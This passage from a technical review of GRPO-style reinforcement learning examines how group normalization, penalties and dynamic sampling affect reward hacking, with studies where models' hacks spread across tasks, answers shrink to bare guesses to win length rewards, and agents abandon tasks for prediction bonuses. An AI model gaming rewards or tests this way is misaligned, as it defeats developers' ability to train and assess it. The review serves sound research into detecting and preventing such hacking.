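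An imperfect detector does produce a training signal, but the signal can favour the kind of hack the detector misses. If it catches 15 of 16 hacks, the missed one gets a normalized reward of +3.75 and the other 15 get −0.25, regardless of the size of the penalty.

Penalties can also have no effect in groups that mix hacks with failures. If hacks earn 1 and failures earn 0, a penalty of 0.5 on each hack halves the gap, but dividing by the standard deviation restores it, so the hacks keep the same positive advantages. Lowering a caught hack's reward to that of a failure stops training from reinforcing the hack, but, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* points out, it doesn't discourage hacking.

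Penalties can discourage a hack more effectively while groups still contain correct answers, because a penalized hack then earns less than a correct answer. Khalifa and colleagues deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each hack they detected during RL. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent in their most susceptible model, and honest performance kept improving.

To penalize hacks, Wu and Tang measured how strongly the model's internal activations in each rollout matched a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, then reduced the reward of rollouts that scored above their group's average. The better version cut the final hack rates to 24.9 percent for Phi-4-mini and 15.1 percent for Llama. The method can still penalize some rollouts in a group where every rollout hacks, provided some match the pattern more strongly than others. If they all match it equally, none is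 above average and none is penalized.

Neither experiment tested a penalty that began only after the hack had filled every group.

### Prompt by prompt, or all at once

Group normalization removes the signal one prompt at a time, as the hack spreads to every response in each group, while batch normalization removes it only when every response in the batch uses the hack.

Suppose half of the 256 rollouts in a batch are hacks and half are failures. If every group of 16 contains 8 hacks, each hack gets an advantage of about +1 under both group and batch normalization. If the hacks instead fill 8 of the 16 groups, batch normalization still gives each hack about +1, but group normalization and the two-step version of REINFORCE++ give every rollout zero.

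Batch normalization therefore keeps reinforcing the hack on prompts where every rollout already uses it, but it also makes penalties added late more useful. If 8 groups consist of hacks and 8 of correct answers, deducting 0.5 from each hack gives the hacks advantages of about −1 and the correct answers about +1. Group normalization gives zeros with or without the penalty. Under batch normalization, penalizing every hack equally has no effect if the whole batch consists of hacks, or if all the other rollouts are failures and the penalized hacks still earn more than they do.

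How much this difference matters depends on how strongly results cluster by prompt. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group is uniform as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's pass rate on that prompt and G is the group size. If the pass rate were 0.25 on every prompt, about 10 percent of groups of eight would be uniform.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight maths answers with an average pass rate of about that size, and 65 to 67 percent were uniform. Much of the gap could come from mixing easy and hard prompts.

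Xin also found that the verifier's errors cluster within groups, with a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight rollouts provide about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones, though shared difficulty could explain part of the clustering too. Xin studied ordinary verifier errors, but hacks could cluster similarly, because every rollout for a problem can exploit the same flaw in its tests.

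Uniform groups are also common during training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 to 45 percent of groups were uniform across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The share early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs, but this doesn't establish causation, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which can affect both numbers. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that the share tended to grow during training in agents that operate phone apps, as it did in the maths run from *EP-GRPO*. None of these counts separates groups where the model has mastered the task from groups where it has learned to hack it.

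### Does a uniform group at least stop reinforcing the hack?

It does stop the reward from reinforcing the hack on that prompt in that step. This is an advantage over batch normalization, which would keep rewarding the hack.

But other prompts can still reinforce the hack, because all prompts update the same weights. Khalifa and colleagues found that what models learned on the arithmetic puzzle carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after training on the puzzle. If hacking can spread between tasks like this, mixed groups on some prompts can strengthen it on prompts whose groups are uniform.

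A zero advantage also leaves existing behavior in place. Suppose 15 rollouts hack and one makes an honest attempt. If the attempt succeeds, it earns the same reward as the hacks, and every advantage is zero. If it fails, its advantage is −3.75. The reward doesn't make honest work more likely in either case.

The main exception is a KL penalty, which Xin notes can still produce a gradient when every advantage is zero. The penalty pulls the trained model towards the reference model, which works against the hack if the reference model rarely hacked, but the pull can be too weak to matter. Wu and Tang used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and Phi-4-mini still reached 99.9 percent.

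A stronger KL penalty can make results worse. Li, Pandey and Chen show that the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference model. In one of their settings, ordinary training reduced hacking, but raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another small effect. When a trainer makes several passes over one batch, uniform groups can pull the model back towards the version that generated the rollouts. This doesn't remove the hack if that version already hacked on every rollout.

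### Restoring the signal in saturated groups

Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward waste computation, so several teams have developed ways to learn from them. When every rollout in a group passes, these methods generally treat the problem as solved.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, collected about 4,300 maths problems that a model had answered correctly on all eight attempts, and trained only on those. Their most effective method is to prompt the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 31.5 across eight benchmarks, compared with 28.9 for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 41.2, compared with 38.7. The solutions had to be wrong throughout, since changing only the final answer of a correct solution gave worse results than GRPO.

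If every pass on a task were a hack, this method would group six hacks with two failures and give each hack +0.54.

Yang and colleagues also tried zero-padding, which adds imaginary rewards of zero before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight passes and three added zeros, every pass gets +0.58, even if it is a hack. Zero-padding helped the smaller model, but on the larger one it scored below GRPO for every number of zeros they tried.

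He and colleagues' method also adds imaginary rewards. When every rollout in a group passes, the imaginary rewards are lower than the real ones, so every pass gets a positive advantage. The method cut the share of uniform groups to between 11 and 18 percent and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

Both teams trained on maths problems with known answers, where a pass usually means the answer is correct. On tasks with exploitable tests, the same methods could go back to reinforcing a hack that GRPO had stopped reinforcing.

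Tan and colleagues' method gives some passing rollouts a negative push by adding a second advantage, which compares the passing rollouts using a judge's grades for their reasoning. This held the zero-advantage share at about 44 percent, and accuracy on the olympiad problems reached 51.3 percent, against 46.3 percent for GRPO. When hacks dominate a group, the method would favour an honest solution only if the group contained one and the judge graded it above the hacks. If the judge gave every rollout the same grade, the second advantage would also be zero.

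## How dividing by the spread makes trivial differences look like progress

A group of rollouts with identical rewards has no effect on a GRPO update, but a tiny difference in reward is enough to give the group full influence. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Rewards of −0.20, −0.21, −0.20 and −0.21 become almost the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the average squared advantage to 1 in any group whose rewards differ, however slightly.

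With a pass/fail reward, this can't happen in a group of failures, because they all score 0. But people often add smaller reward terms for things like short answers, correct formatting or signs of progress. This practice, called reward shaping, gives failures different scores. Once the scores are divided by their spread, a group with no correct answers counts as much as one with both right and wrong answers.

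### A length penalty that taught a model to give up

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a shaped reward. The design came from a real incident, in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7. The reward was

r = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1)

with length in characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest one scores best.

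If a group of failures has rewards from −0.30 to −0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, GRPO turns these into advantages of up to about ±1.4. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give about ±0.12 for this group and about ±0.7 for a group with both right and wrong answers. The mixed group would then affect the update about six times as strongly as the group of failures, but dividing makes their effects about equal.

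Yu compared three treatments, each for 40 steps with 32 prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt. The first was ordinary GRPO. The other two filtered out some groups by setting their advantages to zero. The second treatment did this when every shaped reward in the group was the same, and the third when the group's answers were all right or all wrong. Accuracy on 1,319 held-out problems started near 0.715. It ended at 0.080 without a filter, 0.040 with the filter on shaped reward, and 0.754 with the filter on correctness. These are averages of four runs, though only one used a different random seed. The unfiltered runs ended between 0 and 0.247.

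In the two treatments that failed, the final answers were only about 3 to 18 tokens long. While the model still worked, the shaped-score filter dropped about 2 of the 32 groups per step, compared with 16 to 24 for the correctness filter. The shaped-score filter flagged all 32 only once the model had collapsed and was giving identical wrong answers.

The collapse also lowered the reward that the optimizer was supposed to raise. The penalty can't exceed 0.3, so a model with accuracy 0.715 has a mean reward of at least 0.41, while one with accuracy 0.04 has a mean reward of at most 0.04. If accuracy on the training prompts was similar, the mean raw reward fell by more than a third of a point while the advantages kept their usual size.

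Yu repeated the comparison in the official trainer for DAPO, the method that introduced dynamic sampling. The trainer lets users choose which metric decides whether a group is uniform, and the two runs differed only in that choice. Accuracy ended at 0.160 when the metric was the shaped score and at 0.763 when it was correctness. The trainer had to sample more prompts to fill the batch on 29 of the 40 steps in the correctness run but never in the shaped-score run, and it gave no warning of the problem. DAPO's published recipe filters on accuracy, so the fault affects only people who change that setting while using a shaped reward.

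The table gives the final accuracy in these tests and Yu's others. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that caps the change in probability of a whole answer instead of each token.

| Setting | No filter | Filter on shaped score | Filter on correctness | Runs per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.754 | 4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, official DAPO trainer | not tested | 0.160 | 0.763 | 1 |
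| MATH, 1.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.524 | 1 |
| MATH, 7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.647 | 1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, longest wrong answer scores best | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.754 | 1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, well-formatted wrong answers score best | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.769 | 1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, GSPO | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.734 | 1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 1 |
| MATH, 7B, Dr. GRPO | 0.675 | 0.639 | 0.665 | 1 |

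The model didn't collapse when the reward favoured long or well-formatted wrong answers. Yu suggests this is because padding and formatting leave the answer in place, whereas cutting a response short removes it. These were single runs of 40 steps, so they don't show that such rewards are safe.

The danger also depends on how often whole groups fail. Yu measured a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 91 percent of GSM8K problems, and at most one group in 32 failed entirely. Dividing by the spread would rarely have amplified a length penalty in such groups. But people tend to add reward shaping when a task is hard for the model, which is also when groups that fail entirely are most common.

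### An agent that learned to predict instead of act

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows why making the shaping term very small may not be an effective precaution. Wang trained agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At every step it also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. Over an episode, these prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for completing the task.

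At all three sizes, prediction accuracy rose to 100 percent and task success fell to zero. The first checkpoint with no successes came at training step 30 for the smallest model, 85 for the middle one and 65 for the largest. The agents drifted towards familiar situations that were easy to predict, and stayed there until the 50-step limit. Wang's title refers to the old puzzle of why, if minds minimize surprise as some theories claim, creatures don't simply sit in a dark room.

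When every run in a group fails, all the runs get the same task reward and differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on the bonus, so cutting that weight to a tenth changes nothing as long as the bonus is the main source of differences within the group. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every training run collapsed. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at each weight, compared with about 0.1 without the division. They could grow that large because the trainer computed one standard deviation over all the steps of a group's four runs, up to 200 values.

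Wang then removed only the division. The 4-billion-parameter agent finished at 51.6 percent success, close to the 49.5 percent that ordinary GRPO reached without the prediction bonus. An agent trained with neither the division nor the bonus did just as well, at 52.6 percent, so the bonus didn't help even when it was harmless. Keeping the division but dropping groups of failures also prevented the collapse, but success ended lower, at 39.6 percent, and the filter discarded between 23 and 77 percent of the samples at each step.

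The same bonus didn't cause a collapse under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread, or under the main version of REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A batch usually includes some successes, and the gap of 10 between the rewards for success and failure probably keeps the standard deviation large enough for the bonus to stay small. The bonus would no longer stay small if every attempt in the batch failed. Most of these results come from single training runs, but similar failures occurred in a second environment, the simulated shop WebShop.

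In one run, Wang stopped dividing by the spread 70 steps after the agent's success rate had reached zero, but the agent had no successes in any of the 11 later checks.

### Overconfident probabilities

The division can also distort a reward that has no shaping term. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. Accurate probabilities maximize this reward on average.

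Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the guesses in a group lie slightly above and below it. If the outcome is "yes", the higher guesses earn a little more. If it is "no", they lose more than twice that amount, because the logarithm is steeper near 0.3 than near 0.7. In ten outcomes, seven small gains balance three larger losses on average, so nothing pushes the guesses away from 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each gain and each loss the same size, so the seven gains outweigh the three losses and the guesses keep rising.

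In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with 20 kinds of question, GRPO drove the predictions to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239, but it fell to 0.002 when they stopped dividing by the spread. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, where the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. RLOO and PPO gave well-calibrated predictions in both tests.

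The problem barely showed up in accuracy. If any prediction above 0.5 counts as "yes", the simulated models were right 75 percent of the time with or without the division, and the language models were right 67 and 68 percent of the time. The mean raw reward shows the problem more clearly. For an outcome with a true probability of 0.7, a model that always answers 0.99 averages −1.39, while one that answers 0.7 averages −0.61.

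### What the division optimizes

For pass/fail rewards, there is a precise description of what GRPO maximizes. Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the average update follows the gradient of p, apart from a constant factor. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

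GRPO's objective weights a small gain in pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 percent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this extra emphasis on very easy and very hard questions "question-level difficulty bias".

Because of these weights, GRPO's objective can improve while the model passes less often. Suppose the pass rate on one prompt rises from 95 to 99 percent and the rate on another falls from 55 to 45 percent. The average pass rate drops from 75 to 72 percent. But 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.25 on the first prompt and falls by 0.20 on the second, so the objective goes up.

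On real training data the bias seems moderate. From one model's pass rates on a large set of maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10 or above 90 percent would supply 24.7 percent of GRPO's gradient and 13.9 percent of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent, because in many groups from these problems all eight answers got the same reward and so supplied no gradient. The arcsine result doesn't cover shaped rewards, where Yu and Wang found much worse effects.

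### When several rewards share one sum

Adding rewards together before normalizing hides which of them changed. Suppose a correct answer and good formatting each earn 1. A correct answer with bad formatting and a wrong answer with good formatting both total 1, so they get the same advantage within a group. The mean total reward doesn't separate them either, as in the earlier example of NeMo RL's logs. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

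Dividing by the spread also removes the size of the gap between total rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two rollouts whose totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. All three pairs become −0.71 and +0.71. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then whitens the sums over the batch. Before whitening, the 0 and 2 pair gets ±1.41, twice as much as each of the other pairs.

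GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Suppose three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0 and 1 for formatting. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every rollout, as in GRPO. The paper nevertheless presents this as a case where GDPO gives nonzero advantages.

In the paper's tests, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both methods almost eliminated overlong answers, but the model's accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell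 from 55.4 percent before training to 53.1 percent with GDPO and 50.2 percent with GRPO.

Other teams found separate normalization less useful. Wang tried it on the prediction bonus and avoided the collapse, but the success rate reached only 27.9 and 32.1 percent in two runs, compared with 42.9 and 40.7 percent in matching runs without the bonus. GDPO applies each reward's weight after normalizing, so normalization doesn't cancel a small weight when every attempt in a group fails. It still makes trivial differences in that reward as large as substantial ones before applying the weight.

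Verma tried four versions of a similar method on a search agent with five rewards. None beat a single combined reward that made credit for good behaviour depend on correctness. Verma's explanation is that the five rewards were correlated, so normalizing them separately produced updates that partly cancelled. This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because Verma designed the variants independently, one was unstable and another ran out of memory. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards, but applying the adjustment to GDPO's final stage multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it can't change which rollouts training favours.

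Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, answers under 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63.4% of problems in at least one of four attempts. It solved 22.0% when trained with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, and 21.7% with MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately as GDPO does but omits the final whitening. In both cases the answers shrank to about nine tokens, containing only a guess in the required format.

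Giving brevity only a tenth of the total weight didn't help either, with a result of 0.213. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division cancels that small weight too.

Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers did help. Li and colleagues then reached 0.581, with answers 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone. The same change raised Liu and colleagues' AIME score to 57.7 percent with GDPO and 53.3 percent with GRPO. Under this rule every wrong answer gets 0, so the rewards in a group of wrong answers are identical again. Dividing by the spread can still magnify small differences in length among correct answers, but there it favours one correct answer over another.

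### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO removes the amplification by not dividing by the spread. In Yu's tests it prevented the collapse under all three treatments. On MATH, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.68 and from 0.52 to 0.64 under the two treatments that had ended at zero with GRPO. Wang's agents and the probability forecasts also recovered when the division was removed. Each of Yu's Dr. GRPO results comes from a single run, but three separate groups found that removing the division fixed the failure, which is good evidence that the division was a cause.

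Removing the division by the spread only stops small differences from becoming large. If the second reward is already large, the model can still abandon the task to collect it. Li and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, which removes that division, with equal weights on correctness and brevity. It scored 0.212, no better than GRPO. Like GRPO, it hides the reward level.

Sometimes the amplification is useful. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, GRPO without the division never learned the output format, scoring 0 percent on it in the final evaluation, averaged over five runs. The team attributes this to unstable training. The difference in reward scales may also have contributed, because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When responses in a group had nearly equal correctness rewards, the division would have magnified the differences in their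 format rewards.

Hard problems can also benefit from the extra weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. Dr. GRPO takes smaller steps at the same learning rate, which could explain part of the gap.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, identify an error that occurs with or without the division. A group of eight answers affects training only if it contains at least one pass and one failure, so the mean reward of any group that affects training is at least 1/8. On a problem the model solves 5 percent of the time, a correct answer should get an advantage of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 under Dr. GRPO, but it gets at most 0.875. Wrong answers to very easy problems get too small a penalty for the same reason. Larger groups reduce the error.

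## How discarding uniform groups distorts the reported reward

Recent training recipes, such as the one for long training runs in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, still include dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced to replace uniform groups. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that removing a rollout with zero advantage leaves the group's expected gradient unchanged, so discarding uniform groups does not harm optimization. But if the trainer averages the reward over only the groups that remain, the mean raw reward no longer shows the reward level either.

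### When the trainer takes the average

NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes dynamic sampling roughly as follows:

1. The trainer draws prompts, and the model writes a group of answers to each.
2. The scorer grades the answers, and the trainer computes each group's mean and standard deviation.
3. The trainer discards every group with a standard deviation of zero and stores the rest.
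4. If it has stored too few groups to fill the batch, it draws new prompts and repeats the process, up to a set number of rounds.
5. It drops any surplus groups and updates the model on the full batch.

An average reward computed right after grading covers every answer the model wrote. An average computed after discarding uniform groups covers only mixed groups, which with a pass/fail reward are prompts the model solves only some of the time. With the example settings in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a copy of verl's instructions for DAPO, the model answers 1,536 prompts per round, for up to 10 rounds, to fill a batch of 512. If it took all 10 rounds, the filtered average would describe 512 of 15,360 prompts.

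Suppose a training set has 100 prompts. At first the model never solves 60 of them, solves 20 half the time and always solves the other 20, so the mean reward is 0.30. Later it never solves 10, solves 20 half the time and always solves 70, so the mean is 0.80. Both times, only the 20 prompts it solves half the time produce mixed groups, so the filtered mean is 0.50.

If the run had gone from 0.80 to 0.30 instead, the filtered mean would still be 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if the model had reached 0.80 through a hack that works on every attempt. The amount of resampling would stay the same too, because about one prompt in five yields a mixed group in both cases.

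### When the filtered average does move

For a prompt with pass rate p and a group of G rollouts, the expected mean reward of the group, given that it is mixed, is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

After uniform groups are discarded, the expected mean reward for a prompt is its pass rate minus the chance of an all-pass group, divided by the chance of a mixed group. With groups of eight, pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are reported as 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. The mean of a mixed group of eight stays between 1/8 and 7/8, however bad or good the model is. For a whole set of prompts, the filtered mean is approximately the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators.

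The filtered mean therefore moves when pass rates change among the prompts that the model sometimes solves. If every prompt had the same pass rate and it rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the filtered mean would rise from 0.32 to 0.76, close to the true values. When prompts differ in difficulty, the filtered mean can be far from the true mean. The table shows four possible states of the 100-prompt set, with groups of eight.

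| State | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Mean over all prompts | Filtered mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20, at a pass rate of 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 10 | 20, at a pass rate of 0.5 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 60 | 20, at a pass rate of 0.8 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| D | 40 | 20, at a pass rate of 0.2 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

From A to C, the model improves on only 20 prompts. The filtered mean rises by 0.26 and the full mean by 0.06. From C to D, it masters those 20 prompts and starts to solve 20 new ones. The full mean rises again, but the filtered mean falls from 0.76 to 0.24, which would look like a collapse on a dashboard.

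Hecate0821 (2025), in *[trainer] feat*, a proposed change to verl, calls this problem "Critic-Reward Logging Bias" and describes the logged reward as artificially low, because the filter may discard high-reward samples. That is right for state B, but in state A most of the discarded groups are failures, so the logged reward is too high.

### A radiograph model with an uninformative reward log

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, which never saw the image, read the checklist and decided whether it supported a sentence from a radiology report. The reward was 1 if that verdict agreed with a label extracted from the report, and 0 otherwise. The team ran GRPO three times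 for 40 steps, with 16 checklists per image, using verl with dynamic sampling.

The logged reward averaged between 0.50 and 0.54 over each run's 40 steps. Vosoughi and colleagues write that this log cannot show what the model learned, because verl computed it after replacing every uniform group.

They measured learning separately, on pairs of X-rays from patients outside the training data. Each pair had a sentence that was true of one image and false of the other, according to the labels. The score was the accuracy on images where the sentence was true plus the accuracy on images where it was false, minus 1, so a checker that ignored the images would score zero. The score rose by 12.6 percentage points under a simple rule-based check and by 11.8 under an independent medical model, neither of which had supplied the reward.

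The team had also required evidence that wrongful rejections of true sentences rose by no more than 5 points, and only the rule-based check met that condition. The gain was smaller, at 6.6 points, when measured with the model that supplied the reward.

The unfiltered reward probably rose only a little. In an earlier run with the same settings, accuracy on a fixed set of 64 training images rose from 45.9 to 51.6 percent. With eight images per step, an unfiltered training log might have been too noisy to show a rise of that size clearly. The case is good evidence that a filtered log can't show whether a model is learning, but weaker evidence that the unfiltered log would have shown it.

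The team also recorded rewards for individual sentences, and these records show what the filter removed. In the first of the three runs, only 377 of 1,689 groups (22 percent) were mixed. Groups about fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and fluid in them (edema) were a third of the total but nearly two thirds of the mixed ones. Of the 334 groups about collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), 13 were mixed. The trained models still almost never marked a pneumothorax, and a filtered average gives that failure almost no weight.

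### A training mixture that nobody could reconstruct

When a run covers several kinds of task, filtering also changes how much each task contributes. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model that works in English and eight Indian languages. It states that a task's share of the surviving groups is proportional to its share of the prompts times the fraction of its groups that are mixed.

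In one of their two main runs, 40.5 percent of the prompts were maths and 12.6 percent asked for structured outputs such as JSON. If 20 percent of the maths groups and 80 percent of the structured-output groups were mixed, and therefore kept, structured outputs would supply more of the training data than maths (10.1 percent of all the original groups, against 8.1 percent). This balance would change as the model improved, because prompts drop out when the model always fails or always succeeds at them. The filtered mean could therefore change because the balance of tasks had changed, even if the model performed no differently on any prompt that stayed in the mixture.

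Raj and colleagues could not work out the mixture they had trained on because their logs didn't record which groups were discarded. In one run they examined closely, the filter discarded 22 percent of completions. The logged reward in that run rose from an average of 0.333 over the first eight steps to 0.698 over steps 24 to 49, but the paper doesn't specify whether these averages were computed before or after filtering. The reward on validation prompts in the released model's run also rose, from 0.508 at step 10 to 0.719 at step 40, so at least some of the improvement on rewarded tasks was probably real.

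The released model's score on MATH rose by 36 points, but its F1 score fell by 19 on a task the reward didn't cover, finding answers in passages written in Indian languages. The team tentatively suggests that the rewarded tasks helped English more broadly than they helped the other languages. Without the real mixture, nobody can check whether filtering contributed.

The missing records also weakened a later audit, in which the team compared rewards for Latin-script and Indic-script answers to the same prompt. The Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more on average. If the sample lacked the discarded groups, this difference is probably larger than the average across the whole run, because both scripts would have earned the same reward in every discarded group.

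### Curricula that aim for the middle

A curriculum can have the same effect before training starts. People often choose prompts the model solves about half the time, because the training signal is strongest there. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) tests the model on each candidate prompt, favours prompts whose rewards vary widely and drops those the model never gets right. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), a paper on finding details in large images, describes a recipe that cut 2,133 prompts to 1,358 by removing 759 the model always solved and 16 it never solved. If the remaining prompts averaged 0.50, this selection alone would lower the mean reward from 0.67 to 0.50.

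Selecting prompts once, before the run, changes the initial mean reward, but a later rise still reflects a change in the model. If the curriculum keeps choosing new prompts to hold success near one half, the mean reward stays near 0.50 whether the model improves or declines, because the prompts get harder or easier to match. Logging the reward before filtering doesn't help, because the model never attempts the prompts that the curriculum skips. Detecting a change in the model requires retesting it on prompts that the curriculum can't change.

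*Logics-STEM* (2026) uses a stricter version of dynamic sampling that leaves a group out of the loss if its average score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the average over the remaining groups would always stay within that range. The filter may still be worth having, because in the paper's comparison a run without it collapsed early in both accuracy and answer length. However, that run also lacked a filter on overlong answers, so either filter could have made the difference.

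### What to log

The trainer has all the rewards before it discards anything, so the remedy for dynamic sampling is cheap. It can log four things at each step:

- the mean raw reward over every rollout, including those from all the extra sampling rounds
- the numbers of all-pass, all-fail and mixed groups
- the number of sampling rounds needed to fill the batch
- the same group counts for each task, if the run mixes several

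With a pass/fail reward, the counts are enough to recover the full mean from a filtered one:

full mean = share of all-pass groups + share of mixed groups × filtered mean

In the 100-prompt example, the mean reward over all groups is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30 at first and 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.80 later. *Visual Parallel Search* reports 284 all-correct groups, 38 all-wrong and 478 mixed in an unfiltered run. If the mixed groups averaged 0.50, the mean over all 800 groups was 0.65.

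The all-pass share is informative by itself because it generally grows as the model masters more prompts. The DAPO paper plots this share for its own run, and Bay and Yearick reproduced the shape of that curve by averaging p^32 over a set of maths problems as the pass rates p rose. With one fitted timescale, the R² was 0.92. Every answer in a group can also pass by hacking the reward, so a growing share is a reason to read some of those answers.

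The number of sampling rounds is a weaker signal. If each round draws exactly one batch of prompts and the trainer needs three rounds to fill a batch with mixed groups, between a third and a half of the groups are mixed. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the samples in each of the other groups all passed or all failed.

### What trainers log by default

verl's guide to its settings and metrics, *训练配置参数与指标说明* (updated July 2026), includes the mean score and mean reward in its metric list. The list has no separate mean from before filtering and no count of uniform groups or sampling rounds. A setting that saves the rollouts is off by default. In August 2025, Hecate0821 proposed logging the reward both before and after filtering, but the proposal was still open in March 2026.

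NeMo RL calls the filtered average `filtered_reward`, which makes it harder to mistake for the full average. NVIDIA tells people who use dynamic sampling to monitor this metric, even though it stays at 0.50 in the 100-prompt example. NeMo RL also logs the number of sampling rounds and a count of discarded "valid" samples. That count covers only surplus rollouts from mixed groups, so it can be low even when the filter discarded many samples.

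The image-generation trainer verl-omni logs the share of uniform groups as `zero_std_ratio`, and Hugging Face's trainer logs a similar figure. Neither metric separates all-pass groups from all-fail ones. Yu's filter experiments showed why people using shaped rewards should also count groups by correctness.

Trainers also differ in what they do when there are too few mixed groups to fill a batch. NeMo RL stops with an error if the batch isn't full after the maximum number of rounds, so a run in which nearly every group has become uniform can't continue unnoticed. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, samples 12 times as many prompts as it needs in a single round and gives any unfilled places in the batch zero weight. Training then continues on the remaining mixed groups, and the shortage may go unnoticed unless someone logs the number of unfilled places.

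## Rewards that only compare a model's answers with one another

Logging the raw reward before filtering recovers the level of the scorer's grades if the scorer grades each answer on an absolute scale. But for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a story or a research report, developers increasingly have a judge model compare several answers and train on the results. If all the answers come from the same group, the raw reward is itself relative, and its average can stay the same whether the model improves or gets worse.

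### Why developers compare answers

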